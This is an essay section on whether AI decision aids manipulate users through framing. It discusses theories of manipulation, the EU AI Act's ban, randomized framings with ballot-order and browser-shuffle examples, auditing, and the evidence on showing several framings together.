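Suppose the woman reads the pension opening in four situations. In the first, the model produced it by chance and nobody has measured its effect. In the second, a designer knows that it keeps more people in their jobs but chose it because users found it the clearest. In the third, the designer chose it because it keeps people in their jobs. In the fourth, the designer chose it for the same reason, but a note above the chat explains this purpose. The table shows what each account seems to imply about whether the opening is manipulative.

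| Account | By chance | For clarity | To keep people in their jobs | Same purpose, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, if deliberation must be absent | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing, if any non-rational influence counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the note cancels the effect |
| Hidden influence | Unclear, as nobody is doing the influencing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | No | Only if the designer thinks the pension gets too much attention | Probably not |
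| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Possibly, if the company never cared whether it helped | No | Yes, if she would have used anything that worked | Depends on why she disclosed it |
| Respect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Less likely |

Neither the pressure account nor either version of the bypassing account distinguishes the four situations. This is a serious weakness, because the third seems worse than the first two to almost anyone. The hidden influence account does distinguish the third from the fourth, but it also classifies the designer who only wanted to be clear as manipulative. Since users rarely notice the effect of an opening, she could avoid this only by telling them about it.

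The best way to separate the cases is to ask whether the designer was careless. A designer who chose the opening for clarity wasn't, provided that by "clear" she means that it helps people understand their decision, but one who would have used any words that kept people at work was. A company can also be blamed for carelessness over an opening it arrived at by chance, if it had every opportunity to find out whether the opening helped people and never took an interest. Klenk's tests concern how someone chose a method, so they don't obviously apply where nobody could have known whether the opening helped.

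The accounts differ most on disclosure. If manipulation is hidden influence, a note above the chat disclosing the slant ends it. Under Klenk's account, the designer's motive for adding the note matters too. She may want users to allow for the slant, and so care whether they see their reasons. Or she may have added the note because a lawyer told her to, and be counting on nobody reading it. Whether such notes change what people choose is a separate, empirical question.

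A designer can judge an influence without an agreed definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, whom Noggle cites, recommends identifying the feature of the influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In the third version, someone selected part of the truth for its effect on the woman's answer and let her believe that the tool was neutral. She could reasonably object to that whether or not it counts as manipulation.

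### Where EU law draws the line

Legislators can't leave the word open in the same way. Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, but would limit it to egregious cases that cause real harm. The European Union has already done something similar for AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways, and several conditions have to be met together:

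- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article borrows "materially distorting" from EU consumer law, where it also means impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide differently. According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published the same month, this goes beyond lawful persuasion. Changing someone's mind is therefore not enough, since good advice does that too. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts ultimately decide what the article means.

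The law combines several of the philosophers' conditions. Its term "subliminal" is close to the strict bypassing account, and "deceptive" is close to the trickery account. The law also requires harm, which most of the theories do not. Intention matters less than the word "purposefully" suggests, because the article covers effects as well as aims and, according to the Act's preamble, the harm need not be intended. According to the guidelines, a system can also learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it.

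The pension opening would probably be legal under this article even if the designer chose it to keep people in their jobs and told nobody. The woman can still ask about her father, unpaid leave or anything else, so a court might well find that one slanted question doesn't appreciably impair her ability to decide. If the opening works like an average nudge, she would also find it very hard to prove that she was one of the few whose decision it changed. And she would have to show significant harm, which in the Act's preamble means above all harm to health or finances, and lost afternoons with her father would be hard to count as either.

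A chatbot would come much closer to the ban if it learned of her guilt, kept using that guilt over several weeks, concealed the option of unpaid leave, and so brought her to resign without savings. A wide range of steering falls between that case and the pension opening. Klenk would call it manipulative, but Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit it.

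## Does randomizing the presentation remove the designer's bias?

A designer who doesn't want to steer people could let chance pick the framing. For the woman with the ailing father, a program would toss a virtual coin to decide whether to open with her pension or the afternoons with him. This stops the designer from choosing what each user sees. But some people's choices will still depend on which framing they get, and the designer still decides which framings to include.

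### The case for a draw

The political theorist Martin Wilkinson wrote in 2013 that under a random layout no person is "under anyone else's control", a remark that Ivanković and Moles quote. This fits his view that manipulation requires someone who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. If a coin flip selects the pension opening, the woman may lean toward keeping her job as a result, but nobody has tried to make her stay.

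The political theorist Peter Stone gives a more general account of what a coin contributes in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010). He concludes that three common reasons for deciding by lot, which concern indeterminacy, fairness and incentives, all rely on a single "sanitizing effect". A lottery uses no reasons, so neither bad reasons nor good ones can affect the result. According to a review of his later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he therefore recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

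A company or designer could choose a reflection aid's opening for bad reasons. The company may sell the chatbot to employers who want to keep their staff, or the designer may regret having resigned from a job herself. The woman using the aid can't find out whether either is true, but choosing the opening at random would protect her from both.

Disclosing the random draw also removes a misleading hint. If the company tells the woman in a note that a program picked the first topic at random, she has no reason to think that the AI found her pension especially important.

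### California's ballots

Election officials have randomized the order of candidates on ballots for decades. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, California listed incumbents first until 1975, when it switched to a randomly ordered alphabet. Officials draw the 26 letters one at a time from a shaken container of identical capsules. The resulting alphabet determines the order of candidates in the first of 80 districts. In each following district, the candidate at the top moves to the bottom, so each candidate comes first in about the same number of districts.

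Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to measure the effect of being listed first. They studied 473 candidates in statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. The table shows how many percentage points some of them gained, on average, from being first rather than elsewhere on the ballot.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
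|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Candidates for nonpartisan office | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Being listed first has no detectable effect for the two main parties in general elections. Order seems to matter most when voters know little about the candidates and can't use party labels to tell them apart. In 7 of 59 primaries, the advantage of being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), a study of more than 29,000 local elections in California, reports that candidates listed first receive more votes even when the order is random.

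The lottery leaves the advantage of first place intact, and rotation shares it among the candidates. This works because votes from all 80 districts go into one total, so a candidate's good luck in one district makes up for bad luck in another. A personal decision has no such total, so if the woman keeps her job because she got the pension opening, it doesn't help her that somebody else got the other one.

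A single random ordering can also mislead researchers. The Center for Civic Design's (2025) advice on randomizing ballots repeats an earlier finding that George W. Bush gained 10 points in the 2000 presidential election by being listed first rather than last. Ho and Imai traced this figure to an imbalance in California, where the districts in which the rotation put Bush near the top happened to have more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with all the other positions, his gain fell to about one point, which could easily be chance.

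### Microsoft's faulty shuffle

In 2010, Microsoft began showing European Windows users a screen that offered five web browsers, to settle a competition case. IT World Canada reports that Microsoft's agreement with the European Commission required the browsers to appear in a random order each time the screen was shown. Rivals had opposed listing the browsers alphabetically by maker, because Apple's Safari would always have come first.

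A Slovak technology site soon noticed that the order didn't look random. Rob Weir, a programmer at IBM, then ran Microsoft's code 10,000 times in each of two browsers and described the results in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (2010). The table shows how often each of the five shuffled browsers came last. A fair shuffle would put each one last 20% of the time.

| Browser | Microsoft's code in Internet Explorer | Microsoft's code in Firefox | Corrected shuffle in Internet Explorer |
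|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Firefox | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| Opera | 25% | 12% | 21% |
| Chrome | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| Safari | 6% | 53% | 19% |

Microsoft's mistake was to shuffle the browsers with a sorting routine, which orders a list by comparing two items at a time, using a rule the programmer supplies. Microsoft's rule ignored the items and chose which went first at random each time. But sorting only works if the comparisons are consistent. If A goes before B and B goes before C, the routine may put A before C without comparing them.

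A list of three items shows how this produces unequal odds. One simple sorting method starts with A, B, C and compares B with A, and a random rule swaps them half the time. It then compares C with whichever item is now second. Half the time C stays last and the sorting ends. Otherwise C moves up, and one more random comparison places it first or second. C therefore ends up last 50% of the time, and first or second 25% of the time each, when each figure should be a third. Different browsers presumably used different sorting methods, which would explain why the same code usually put Internet Explorer last in one browser and Safari last in another.

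The standard solution, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, dates from 1938. It draws one of the five browsers for one position, then one of the remaining four for the next, and so on, which makes all 120 orders equally likely. Microsoft changed its code within about a week of Weir's analysis and confirmed the change, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot*.

IT Pro's *Expert questions randomness of browser ballot* reports that some bloggers had suspected Microsoft of rigging the screen because users might prefer the last position. Weir thought it was a beginner's error, one that worked against Microsoft if people tend to pick what they see first. A company can give up control over an order and still produce a slanted one. This can also happen without a computer, as in the American draft lottery of 1940, which Elster (1987) describes in *Taming Chance*. The lottery used serial numbers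 from 1 to 9,000, and none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which is practically impossible if someone has mixed them properly.

### What a fair draw changes

Even a perfect shuffle leaves people's dependence on the framing untouched. Suppose 60% of users stay in their jobs after the pension opening and 40% after the opening about the father. If a fair coin picks the opening, half of users get each, and the share who stay is

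½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50%.

The apparent balance hides what happens to individuals. Each user belongs to one of four groups, depending on what they would do after each opening. Nobody can observe the size of the last group, so it appears as *d* in the table.

| Group | After the pension opening | After the father opening | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays regardless | Stays | Stays | 40% − *d* |
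| Leaves regardless | Leaves | Leaves | 40% − *d* |
| Follows the opening | Stays | Leaves | 20% + *d* |
| Goes against the opening | Leaves | Stays | *d* |

The last two groups, the frame-dependent choosers, together make up 20% + 2*d* of users. That is at least a fifth of users, and could in principle be all of them, since *d* can be as high as 40%. Whether these people keep their jobs depends on the coin flip.

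Using the pension opening for everyone would leave as many people dependent on the framing as the coin does. If *d* is zero, all 20 of the frame-dependent users in every 100 would stay, whereas with the coin about 10 would stay and 10 would leave. The coin replaces the designer in choosing their opening and changes how many go each way, but the opening still determines what they do. The 50% figure is only the midpoint between the results of the two openings, not the share who would stay if nothing influenced them.

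Spiekermann (2021) argues that people who lose a lottery are owed a true statement that the result could easily have gone the other way. A designer who used a real draw could truthfully tell the woman this, but it might not comfort her much. A hospital that draws lots for a kidney decides which of two patients gets something they both want, whereas this draw would have decided what she herself seemed to want.

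Randomizing doesn't free a well-informed designer from responsibility for the overall result, either. In Ivanković and Moles's example, the cafeteria expert Carolyn can predict the effects of random layouts as well as planned ones. Likewise, a designer who has tested both openings knows that choosing between them by coin flip will leave about half of her users in their jobs. If she uses the coin, she chooses that result but gives up control over which users stay.

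### Who decides what goes into the draw?

The frame set, the list of framings from which the program draws, gives the designer another way to influence the result. Suppose she adds a third opening about how hard it is to find a secure job, and it also leads 60% of users to stay. If each opening now has an equal chance, the share who stay is

(60% + 60% + 40%) / 3 ≈ 53%.

With nine openings about money and security and one about the father, 58% of users would stay. In general, if the draw picks an opening about money and security with probability *w*, then 40% + 20% × *w* of users stay. The designer can get any result between 40% and 60% without interfering with the draw. She may even do this unintentionally, since if she finds it easier to write about pensions than about dying parents, her list will include more openings about pensions.

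She could correct for this by treating the two openings about the job as one kind and giving each kind a 50% chance. But then she has to judge which openings are of the same kind. She could group an opening about unpaid leave with the ones about the job, group it with the one about the father, or treat it as a third kind and give each kind a one-in-three chance.

Real lotteries have the same problem. Elster describes a New Jersey case in which a jury list had some 180,000 names for only 130,000 people in the relevant age group, so almost 40% of them had two chances of selection. In its 1832 land lottery, Georgia deliberately gave orphans and Revolutionary War veterans two chances. A frame set could contain either kind of double entry, and testing only the draw would not reveal it.

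A second lottery can't settle what belongs on the list, because somebody would have to write the list for that lottery too. Elster similarly notes that when matching options to the possible results of a draw, a person has to pick at some stage. A lottery also can't select a framing that nobody thought of, so no draw will bring up unpaid leave if none of the openings mentions it.

Dividing the work among different people may help. Elster recalls that Darius and his rivals agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and that Darius made sure he won by taking his horse there beforehand with a mare. One of Elster's remedies for such natural lotteries is to let one person propose the event and another decide what each outcome means. Similarly, people who left work to care for a parent could write half of the chatbot's openings, people who kept their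 jobs could write the other half, and the company could run the draw. Someone would still have to choose those two groups and give them equal weight, but the company could no longer tilt the list on its own.

### Why draw when something better is known?

Sunstein and Thaler saw no reason to arrange a cafeteria's food at random when the director knows a better order, and Grill writes that randomizing to avoid intentional nudging "seems silly".

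Some arithmetic supports their point. Suppose 20 users in every 100 follow the opening, the same choice is best for all of them, and the designer has a probability *p* of knowing which choice that is. If she gives everyone the opening she thinks best, she can expect to serve 20*p* of them well. If she flips a coin to choose each user's opening, she can expect to serve 10 well. She therefore does better by using her own judgment whenever she is more likely to be right than wrong.

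That settles the matter for fruit and cake. It would also be foolish to toss a coin over whether to suggest that someone wait until morning before resigning in anger. But in the pension and father cases, the designer has no good reason to think she knows which choice is better for people she has never met. She may feel sure anyway, and Stone's argument is strongest then, because users would have to trust a judgment they can't check. Tossing a coin also limits the damage, because it misleads about 10 people rather than all 20, as a single wrong opening would.

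A more serious objection is that the designer doesn't have to pick between two one-sided openings. If she picks one by coin flip, the openings are balanced across users, but each user still gets only half of the considerations. She could instead mention both the pension and the afternoons and flip the coin only for their order, because neither order is better and she has to choose one. It is a further question whether showing people several complete framings helps, but in general a designer should first include what users need and then randomize the choices that remain.

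Ivanković and Moles point out that full randomization could cause harm. In a cafeteria, it might put food with added iron in the most prominent place, endangering customers with hemochromatosis. The manager could remove such layouts before the draw, but Ivanković and Moles ask why, once we have "dirtied our hands" with choice architecture, we shouldn't also remove layouts that do no good. Continuing in this way would leave only the layout the manager likes best.

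But she doesn't have to continue. California decides which candidates qualify before it draws the alphabet, and this doesn't entitle officials to rank the candidates who remain. A designer could likewise exclude openings that are false, conceal an option or play on guilt, and then draw from the rest. Ivanković and Moles rightly doubt that such a limited draw eliminates choice architecture. But the coin was a response to a complaint about steering, and a designer isn't steering if she applies the same rules to every opening, whichever choice it favours. The danger is that she picks the rules for their effect. A ban on "emotional" openings, for example, would remove more openings about the father than about the pension, even though it sounds impartial.

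Ivanković and Moles also argue that randomizing hardly makes sense in some settings. They can't picture what it would mean to randomize the layout of a park, or how a doctor could randomize his framing once a patient has asked for help. Software avoids the practical difficulty because it can easily choose a new opening at random for each conversation. But a patient expects the doctor to use his judgment, and the woman may likewise assume that the AI's first question is a response to what she wrote. If it isn't, the AI should tell her.

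### Randomizing with a language model

A developer could randomize the presentation once for each user or at every turn, or could generate several answers to the same message and pick one at random.

Drawing once for each user is simplest, but it doesn't give any one user a balanced conversation. Drawing at every turn exposes the woman to both sides, but the split can be uneven in a short conversation. If a coin decides in each of ten turns whether the AI brings up the job or the father, about one conversation in nine will split eight to two or worse. Alternating between the topics avoids this, much as California rotates its alphabet instead of drawing a new one for every district. The developer would then need to randomize only the first turn, which may matter most because the woman's first answer affects what the AI can follow up on.

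Picking at random from several generated answers preserves any bias the model has toward some framings, though it looks like the easiest method because language models already involve chance. A model writes by drawing one word or part of a word after another, using probabilities that come from its training, and nothing makes those probabilities equal for different framings. If a model opens with money nine times out of ten, a random pick from its answers will also open with money nine times out of ten. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, ChatGPT gave the same direct answer in all 20 attempts, so picking one at random would have made no difference.

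Developers can adjust how randomly a model chooses its words. At the lowest setting, it always picks the most likely word, and higher settings bring the odds of different words closer together. But if every word were equally likely, the model would write gibberish. Equal odds make sense only for choosing from a list of framings, which again raises the question of who writes the list.

Asking the model to choose a framing at random doesn't solve the problem either, because its habits will influence that choice too. Ordinary code should pick the topic at random and pass it to the model to raise. Even then, the model might describe the pension in vivid detail and the father in a few vague words, or usually put the costs before the benefits. The developer can prevent this in the opening by using fixed, human-written sentences, as Reflecti-Mate does with the questions that introduce new topics.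 Later turns have to respond to what the user says, so the developer can only check those for such habits afterwards.

### What an auditor could check

Weir was surprised that nobody at Microsoft had caught the faulty shuffle before users did, and he suggested that the European Commission demand regular audits of the browser order. An auditor of a reflection aid could start with the test he used, the chi-square test. It measures how far the observed counts are from equal shares, and how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Chance would practically never produce a gap as large as the one from Microsoft's code, but it would produce one as large as the corrected shuffle's about 15% of the time, which gives no cause for suspicion.

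An auditor would need about 780 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting that a supposedly even draw between two openings is really split 55 to 45. A single user can't learn much by starting the chat a few times. If she starts it three times, even a fair draw has a one in four chance of giving her the same opening every time.

The auditor should also test groups of users separately. Microsoft's code put Internet Explorer last 50% of the time in one browser and 6% in the other, so a count drawn equally from both would have shown 28%, much closer to the correct 20%. A reflection aid could also look fair overall while giving the pension opening mostly to people who mention debts.

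Weir notes that equal counts don't prove the order is random, because a program that goes through the list in turn would also produce them. The auditor therefore needs the code or a log of the draws. Ho and Imai checked California's officials by looking for letters that stayed unusually close together or far apart across 23 drawn alphabets. About 30% of the time, chance would produce a pattern at least as uneven as the one they found, so they had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the capsules.

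None of these tests reveals a slanted frame set. To find one, an auditor would have to read the list of openings, the rejected openings and the reasons for rejecting them, and a sample of conversations to see whether the model gives each topic equal care. She should also see how the list has changed. A randomized aid is a continuous experiment on its users, and its records show which openings keep the most people in their jobs. An auditor can use those records to measure the tool's influence, but the company can also use them to decide which openings to add.

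## Does showing several framings help?

A random draw gives each user only one framing. A designer could instead show the woman with the ailing father several framings of her decision and let her compare them.

Showing a user several framings might help her by cancelling the pull of any single one. It might also show her that her answer depends on the framing, which can be useful even if nothing cancels out. For example, a patient might accept surgery after hearing the survival rate but hesitate after hearing the death rate. The wording still sways her, but she has learned that she hasn't made up her mind.

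### Survival and mortality together

Most experiments with combined framings come from medicine. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave people figures on surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery was much more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying. It was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to various dates. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a later review, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than death. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in real decisions.

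If the two wordings cancelled out, people who saw both should choose somewhere between those who saw only the first and those who saw only the second. Peng, He and colleagues (2013) tested this on 404 first-year medical students in China in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*. The students imagined either having cancer or advising a patient who had it. Of 100 people who had surgery, 50 would survive the operation and 40 would be alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation therapy, all would survive the treatment but 20 would be alive after five years. The students read how many people lived, how many died, or both, and answered on a scale from 1 (sure of radiation) to 6 (sure of surgery). The table gives the average answers.

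| | Survivors only | Both | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Choosing for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |

Among the advisers, results for the combined version fell between those for the other two, but were closer to those for the survivors version and did not differ significantly from them. Students who chose for themselves showed no significant framing effect, so the combined version had little framing effect to cancel. Peng and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the framing effect differed significantly between choosers and advisers.

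In other experiments too, people shown both framings responded more like those shown only the positive framing. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia a graph of how many patients were still alive over time, a graph of how many had died, or both. Peng and colleagues report that people who saw only deaths were less likely to want preventive surgery than either of the other groups. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a trial in which people compared a more effective but more toxic treatment with a milder one. The toxic treatment appealed less to those who read the negative version than to those who read the positive version or both.

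But people shown both framings don't always choose as they would from survival figures alone. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave people lung cancer figures from earlier framing studies without naming the disease. When patients saw both survival and mortality at three points in time, they preferred the treatment that mortality figures alone would have led them to prefer. When patients and doctors saw data at six points, they preferred the treatment that people in earlier studies had preferred after seeing survival figures. A comparison with earlier studies is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, but the result suggests that the amount of data can affect choices even when people see both framings.

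Armstrong and colleagues also tested how well people understood the graphs, and those who saw only deaths made more mistakes than those who saw survival or both. The deaths group may have responded differently from the other two because its graph was harder to read. If so, adding the survival graph corrected a misunderstanding, and people who saw both graphs responded like those who saw only survival because both groups understood the data. The result therefore doesn't show that the survival figure usually outweighs the deaths figure when people see both.

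### Is the combined version neutral?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks doctors can avoid choosing between frames by giving both figures. In *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?* (2014), he cites three studies to argue that framing effects tend to disappear when people get full information. DeKay's more recent experiments make this less certain, because framing effects persisted with complete descriptions.

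Gigerenzer's other reason is stronger. Like Sher and McKenzie, he thinks a doctor who gives only one figure hints at a recommendation, and that giving both removes the hint, whatever the patient then chooses. In experiments he cites, 80–94% of participants chose the survival figure to describe a treatment when the alternative had lower survival, and fewer did so when the alternative had higher survival. Gigerenzer also points out that the patient can't learn from either figure how likely she is to survive without surgery. Comparing her chances with and without surgery would probably help her more than hearing the same information in two forms.

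In *Beyond Nudging*, a 2019 law article, Godi makes a similar case for food labels such as "75% fat-free / 25% fat", which already appear on ground meat in American shops. Behavioural economists say that no information is neutral, and their opponents say that regulation restricts autonomy. Godi argues that requiring both percentages avoids both problems, because it gives shoppers more information without pushing them toward or away from the meat. Few researchers have studied such labels, or combined frames in general. Godi quotes a survey of a decade of framing research in which only 3.2% of studies examined combined frames.

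Giving both figures is an easy improvement for a reflection aid when the same fact has two wordings. "Your savings would cover 60% of your spending and leave 40% uncovered" is barely longer than either half. But a fact often has more than two equivalent wordings, so a designer who shows two still chooses which two. For example, a drug that raises survival from 90% to 92% also cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, or by a fifth.

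### Can doctors remove the effect?

Chwang wants doctors to remove framing effects before asking for consent, but Director doubts that they can. One reason, given in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, is that a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one first, and the order will influence the patient. The doctor could also warn the patient about order effects, but Director suspects that this might bring the problem back at another level.

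The reply is awkward for Gigerenzer but doesn't affect Chwang, who also denies that presenting every frame solves the problem. Chwang distinguishes between disclosing information and removing ignorance. If a doctor had a magic hat that gave its wearer medical knowledge, patients who put it on could give valid consent without hearing any explanation. Chwang likewise cares about whether the patient is still subject to the framing effect, not how many figures she has heard.

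Chwang relies instead on a questionnaire about each treatment's advantages and disadvantages, so Director's doubts about teaching people to recognise biases don't apply to it. Woodhead tested a debiasing questionnaire with lung cancer scenarios in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*. Framing affected younger adults when the data came as probabilities, but Woodhead found no effect among those who had filled out the questionnaire. This suggests that making people work through their reasons may reduce framing effects more than showing them a second figure, though the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect.

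None of the experiments above compared the same two figures in both orders, so we don't know how much the order matters. Peng and colleagues' results allow a rough limit. If a version with the figures in another order also fell somewhere between the two single versions, it could differ from the one they used by at most 0.87 points. That is 70% of the original gap among the advisers, so the order could have anything from no effect to a large one.

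Evidence from other settings suggests a smaller effect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, moving an AI summary up the page had a much smaller effect than the wording has in the Asian disease problem. Being listed first helped some candidates on California's ballots, but voters can stop reading partway through a long list of names, while a patient who hears a ten-word sentence hears both halves. The order of two figures in one sentence therefore probably matters much less than leaving one out. Order could matter more with longer framings, such as paragraphs about a pension and a father, because people may well skim the later ones.

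### What answers under two frames reveal

Even where framings don't cancel out, people's answers under different framings carry information about what they want. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck 2018, published in a journal in 2020) gives a method for extracting that information, which works even if each person sees only one frame.

Suppose a designer randomly assigns people to two frames. Under the frame that favours option A, 60% choose A. Under the frame that favours B, 30% do. If nobody moves against the frame, the 30% who chose A when the frame favoured B would also have chosen it when the frame favoured A. By the same reasoning, the 40% who chose B when the frame favoured A would have chosen B under either frame. The remaining 30% are frame-dependent choosers. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

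30 / (30 + 40) ≈ 43%.

So most people whose choice doesn't depend on the frame prefer B, although 60% chose A under one of the frames. Goldin and Reck's own example is a company that wants to use customers' data for advertising. If 40% share their data when they have to opt in and 65% do when they have to opt out, then 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those prefer to share.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

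- The two groups must be alike, which random assignment takes care of.
- The frame must not change what people actually want. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect.
- People who choose the same option under both frames must really prefer it.
- Nobody may move against the frame.

If a few people go against the frame, the method wrongly counts them as consistent choosers, half for A and half for B, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. In the example, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer A would then be below 43%. If 10% of people went against the frame, only 20% would always choose A and 30% would always choose B, so the true share would be 40%.

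The assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer can also fail. If users stay in their jobs under either opening because neither mentioned unpaid leave, they may all be making the same mistake, and comparing the two openings would not reveal it. Emphasis frames may also violate the second assumption, because an opening that reminds the woman of her pension may change what she wants, much as the weather can change what someone wants to drink.

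None of this shows which option the frame-dependent 30% prefer. The share of everyone who prefers A could be anywhere from 30%, if they all prefer B, to 60%, if they all prefer A. Without the assumption that nobody moves against the frame, the range widens to anywhere from 0 to 90%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people could therefore prefer one option even though most choose the other under every frame.

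Frame-dependent people often want different things from everyone else. People may follow a default because the choice matters too little to them to justify the effort of thinking it through. In that case, those who resist the default tend to have a lot at stake, and they may have different preferences. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling. People who leave their jobs whichever opening they get may likewise have rich families or very sick parents, so their choices are a poor guide to what the undecided woman should do.

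Researchers can narrow the gap by comparing people of similar age, income and so on, or by changing how carefully people choose. For example, they could ask some participants to memorise a ten-digit number, which would probably make them rely more on the frame without changing what they want. Comparing them with undistracted participants shows what people prefer when they have the attention to resist the frame. A developer could do something similar by giving randomly chosen users more time. But some people may have no preference to find, in which case the calculation should cover only the consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck mention this view without adopting it.

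Goldin and Reck warn that if researchers show each person both frames to see who changes their answer, the order of the frames can itself affect what people choose. Someone may also repeat her first answer to avoid looking fickle. The designer of a reflection aid might accept these problems, since she wants to help one person, not measure a population. She could ask the woman how strongly she leans toward leaving after a framing about her father, and again after one about her pension. If the two answers differ widely, the woman has learned that her decision depends on which consideration she has in mind. If they agree, she has learned less, because she may only be repeating her first answer.

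### Is it rational to change one's answer?

A woman who leans toward leaving under one framing and toward staying under another need not be irrational, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in a 2022 article, *Rational framing effects*. He accepts that some frames only trigger a response, as in the Asian disease problem, but argues that others bring out different reasons for or against the same act. Shakespeare's Macbeth would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty, although he knows that taking the throne means murdering the king. Bermúdez thinks this pattern can be rational because each description brings out something that matters to Macbeth. A person who kept to one description would be ignoring part of the decision.

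This is a better defence of showing several emphasis frames than the hope that they cancel out, because the afternoons with her father and the security of her pension are both real considerations, and neither is a distortion that the other needs to correct.

The journal printed Bermúdez's article with more than two dozen commentaries, and several commentators thought his explanation was wrong. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that experiments on framing often assume the frames are equivalent. If they are not, a change of answer is not a framing effect and is not evidence about whether people are rational. This objection matters most for the numerical experiments. A question about a pension is clearly not a rewording of a question about a father, so changing one's answer between them needs less defence.

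Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The rule that a new description shouldn't change a preference assumes that a rational person can rank any two options, which they doubt. If the woman has no settled ranking of leaving and staying, a frame that tips her one way doesn't overturn a preference. This seems to fit her better than it fits Macbeth's circle of preferences. It also suggests that she should take a changed answer as a sign that she is undecided, not that she has two firm but conflicting preferences.

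Other commentators thought Bermúdez had focused too heavily on the person choosing and neglected the speaker. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats a frame as implicit testimony, so a rational listener adjusts to what the speaker seems to be saying. *Even simple framing effects are rational* (2022) similarly explains many framing effects by the ordinary rules of conversation. If they are right, showing several framings removes a source of information, because the listener can no longer infer a recommendation from the wording. That would be a real loss with a good doctor, but a smaller one with an AI whose first question may have nothing to do with the woman's case.

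Another difficulty is that even a rational conflict has to end in a decision. Macbeth can hold both descriptions in mind, but he will either kill the king or not. Seeing several framings may show the woman why her decision is hard without making it easier.

### Three framings of one decision

For the woman with the ailing father, a reflection aid might offer these three framings:

> Your father can no longer manage alone, and you may not have many good years left with him. If you left your job, you could spend that time together.

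> Your salary supports you now, and your pension will support you when you are old. If you left, you would lose the salary and reduce the pension, and you might not find another job this secure.

> You may not have to choose between your job and your father. You could ask about unpaid leave or shorter hours, share the care with your brother, or pay someone to help for part of the week.

The AI could then ask which of the three framings is closest to how she has been thinking, and what all three leave out. Her answer to the first question would show her which framing she started with. The second question would give her a chance to add something the designer hadn't thought of, such as what her father wants.

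Existing AI systems do parts of this. The balanced political answers that Stray and colleagues tested got modest approval from both sides, but approval doesn't show that readers thought any better or decided differently. Li and colleagues' chatbot had people imagine an opponent's reasoning, and more of its users changed their answers, but that exercise was only one part of the conversation and may not have caused the change. Reflecti-Mate takes people through different kinds of thought one at a time. None of these experiments showed people several framings of one personal decision side by side and recorded what they then did.

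Conlon and Schwardmann's results give some reason for optimism. If even a lopsided conversation can bring people with opposite leanings closer together, three deliberately different framings might do more.

Showing several framings also has drawbacks. The three framings above take only about 100 words, but doing the same at each of 20 turns would add 2,000 words to the woman's reading, and she would probably start skipping. The added information can also sway people. Mazur and Hickam's patients saw both wordings each time, yet their preferences changed with the amount of data.

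Equal space can also suggest equal importance. Suppose the woman has already written that her pension is tiny and her savings are large. A full paragraph about financial security would then make a minor worry look like half of the problem. To leave it out, the AI would have to judge what matters to her, which showing several framings was supposed to avoid, though here the judgment would rest on something she said. The third framing would likewise need rewriting if her employer had already refused unpaid leave.

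The designer words the framings and, as with a random draw, also chooses which ones can appear. Each framing affects how the others look. Next to the third, the first two both seem drastic, and the woman may choose shorter hours because they look like a sensible compromise. A designer who wanted to keep people in work could include the third framing for that reason, even though it would also be useful to many users.

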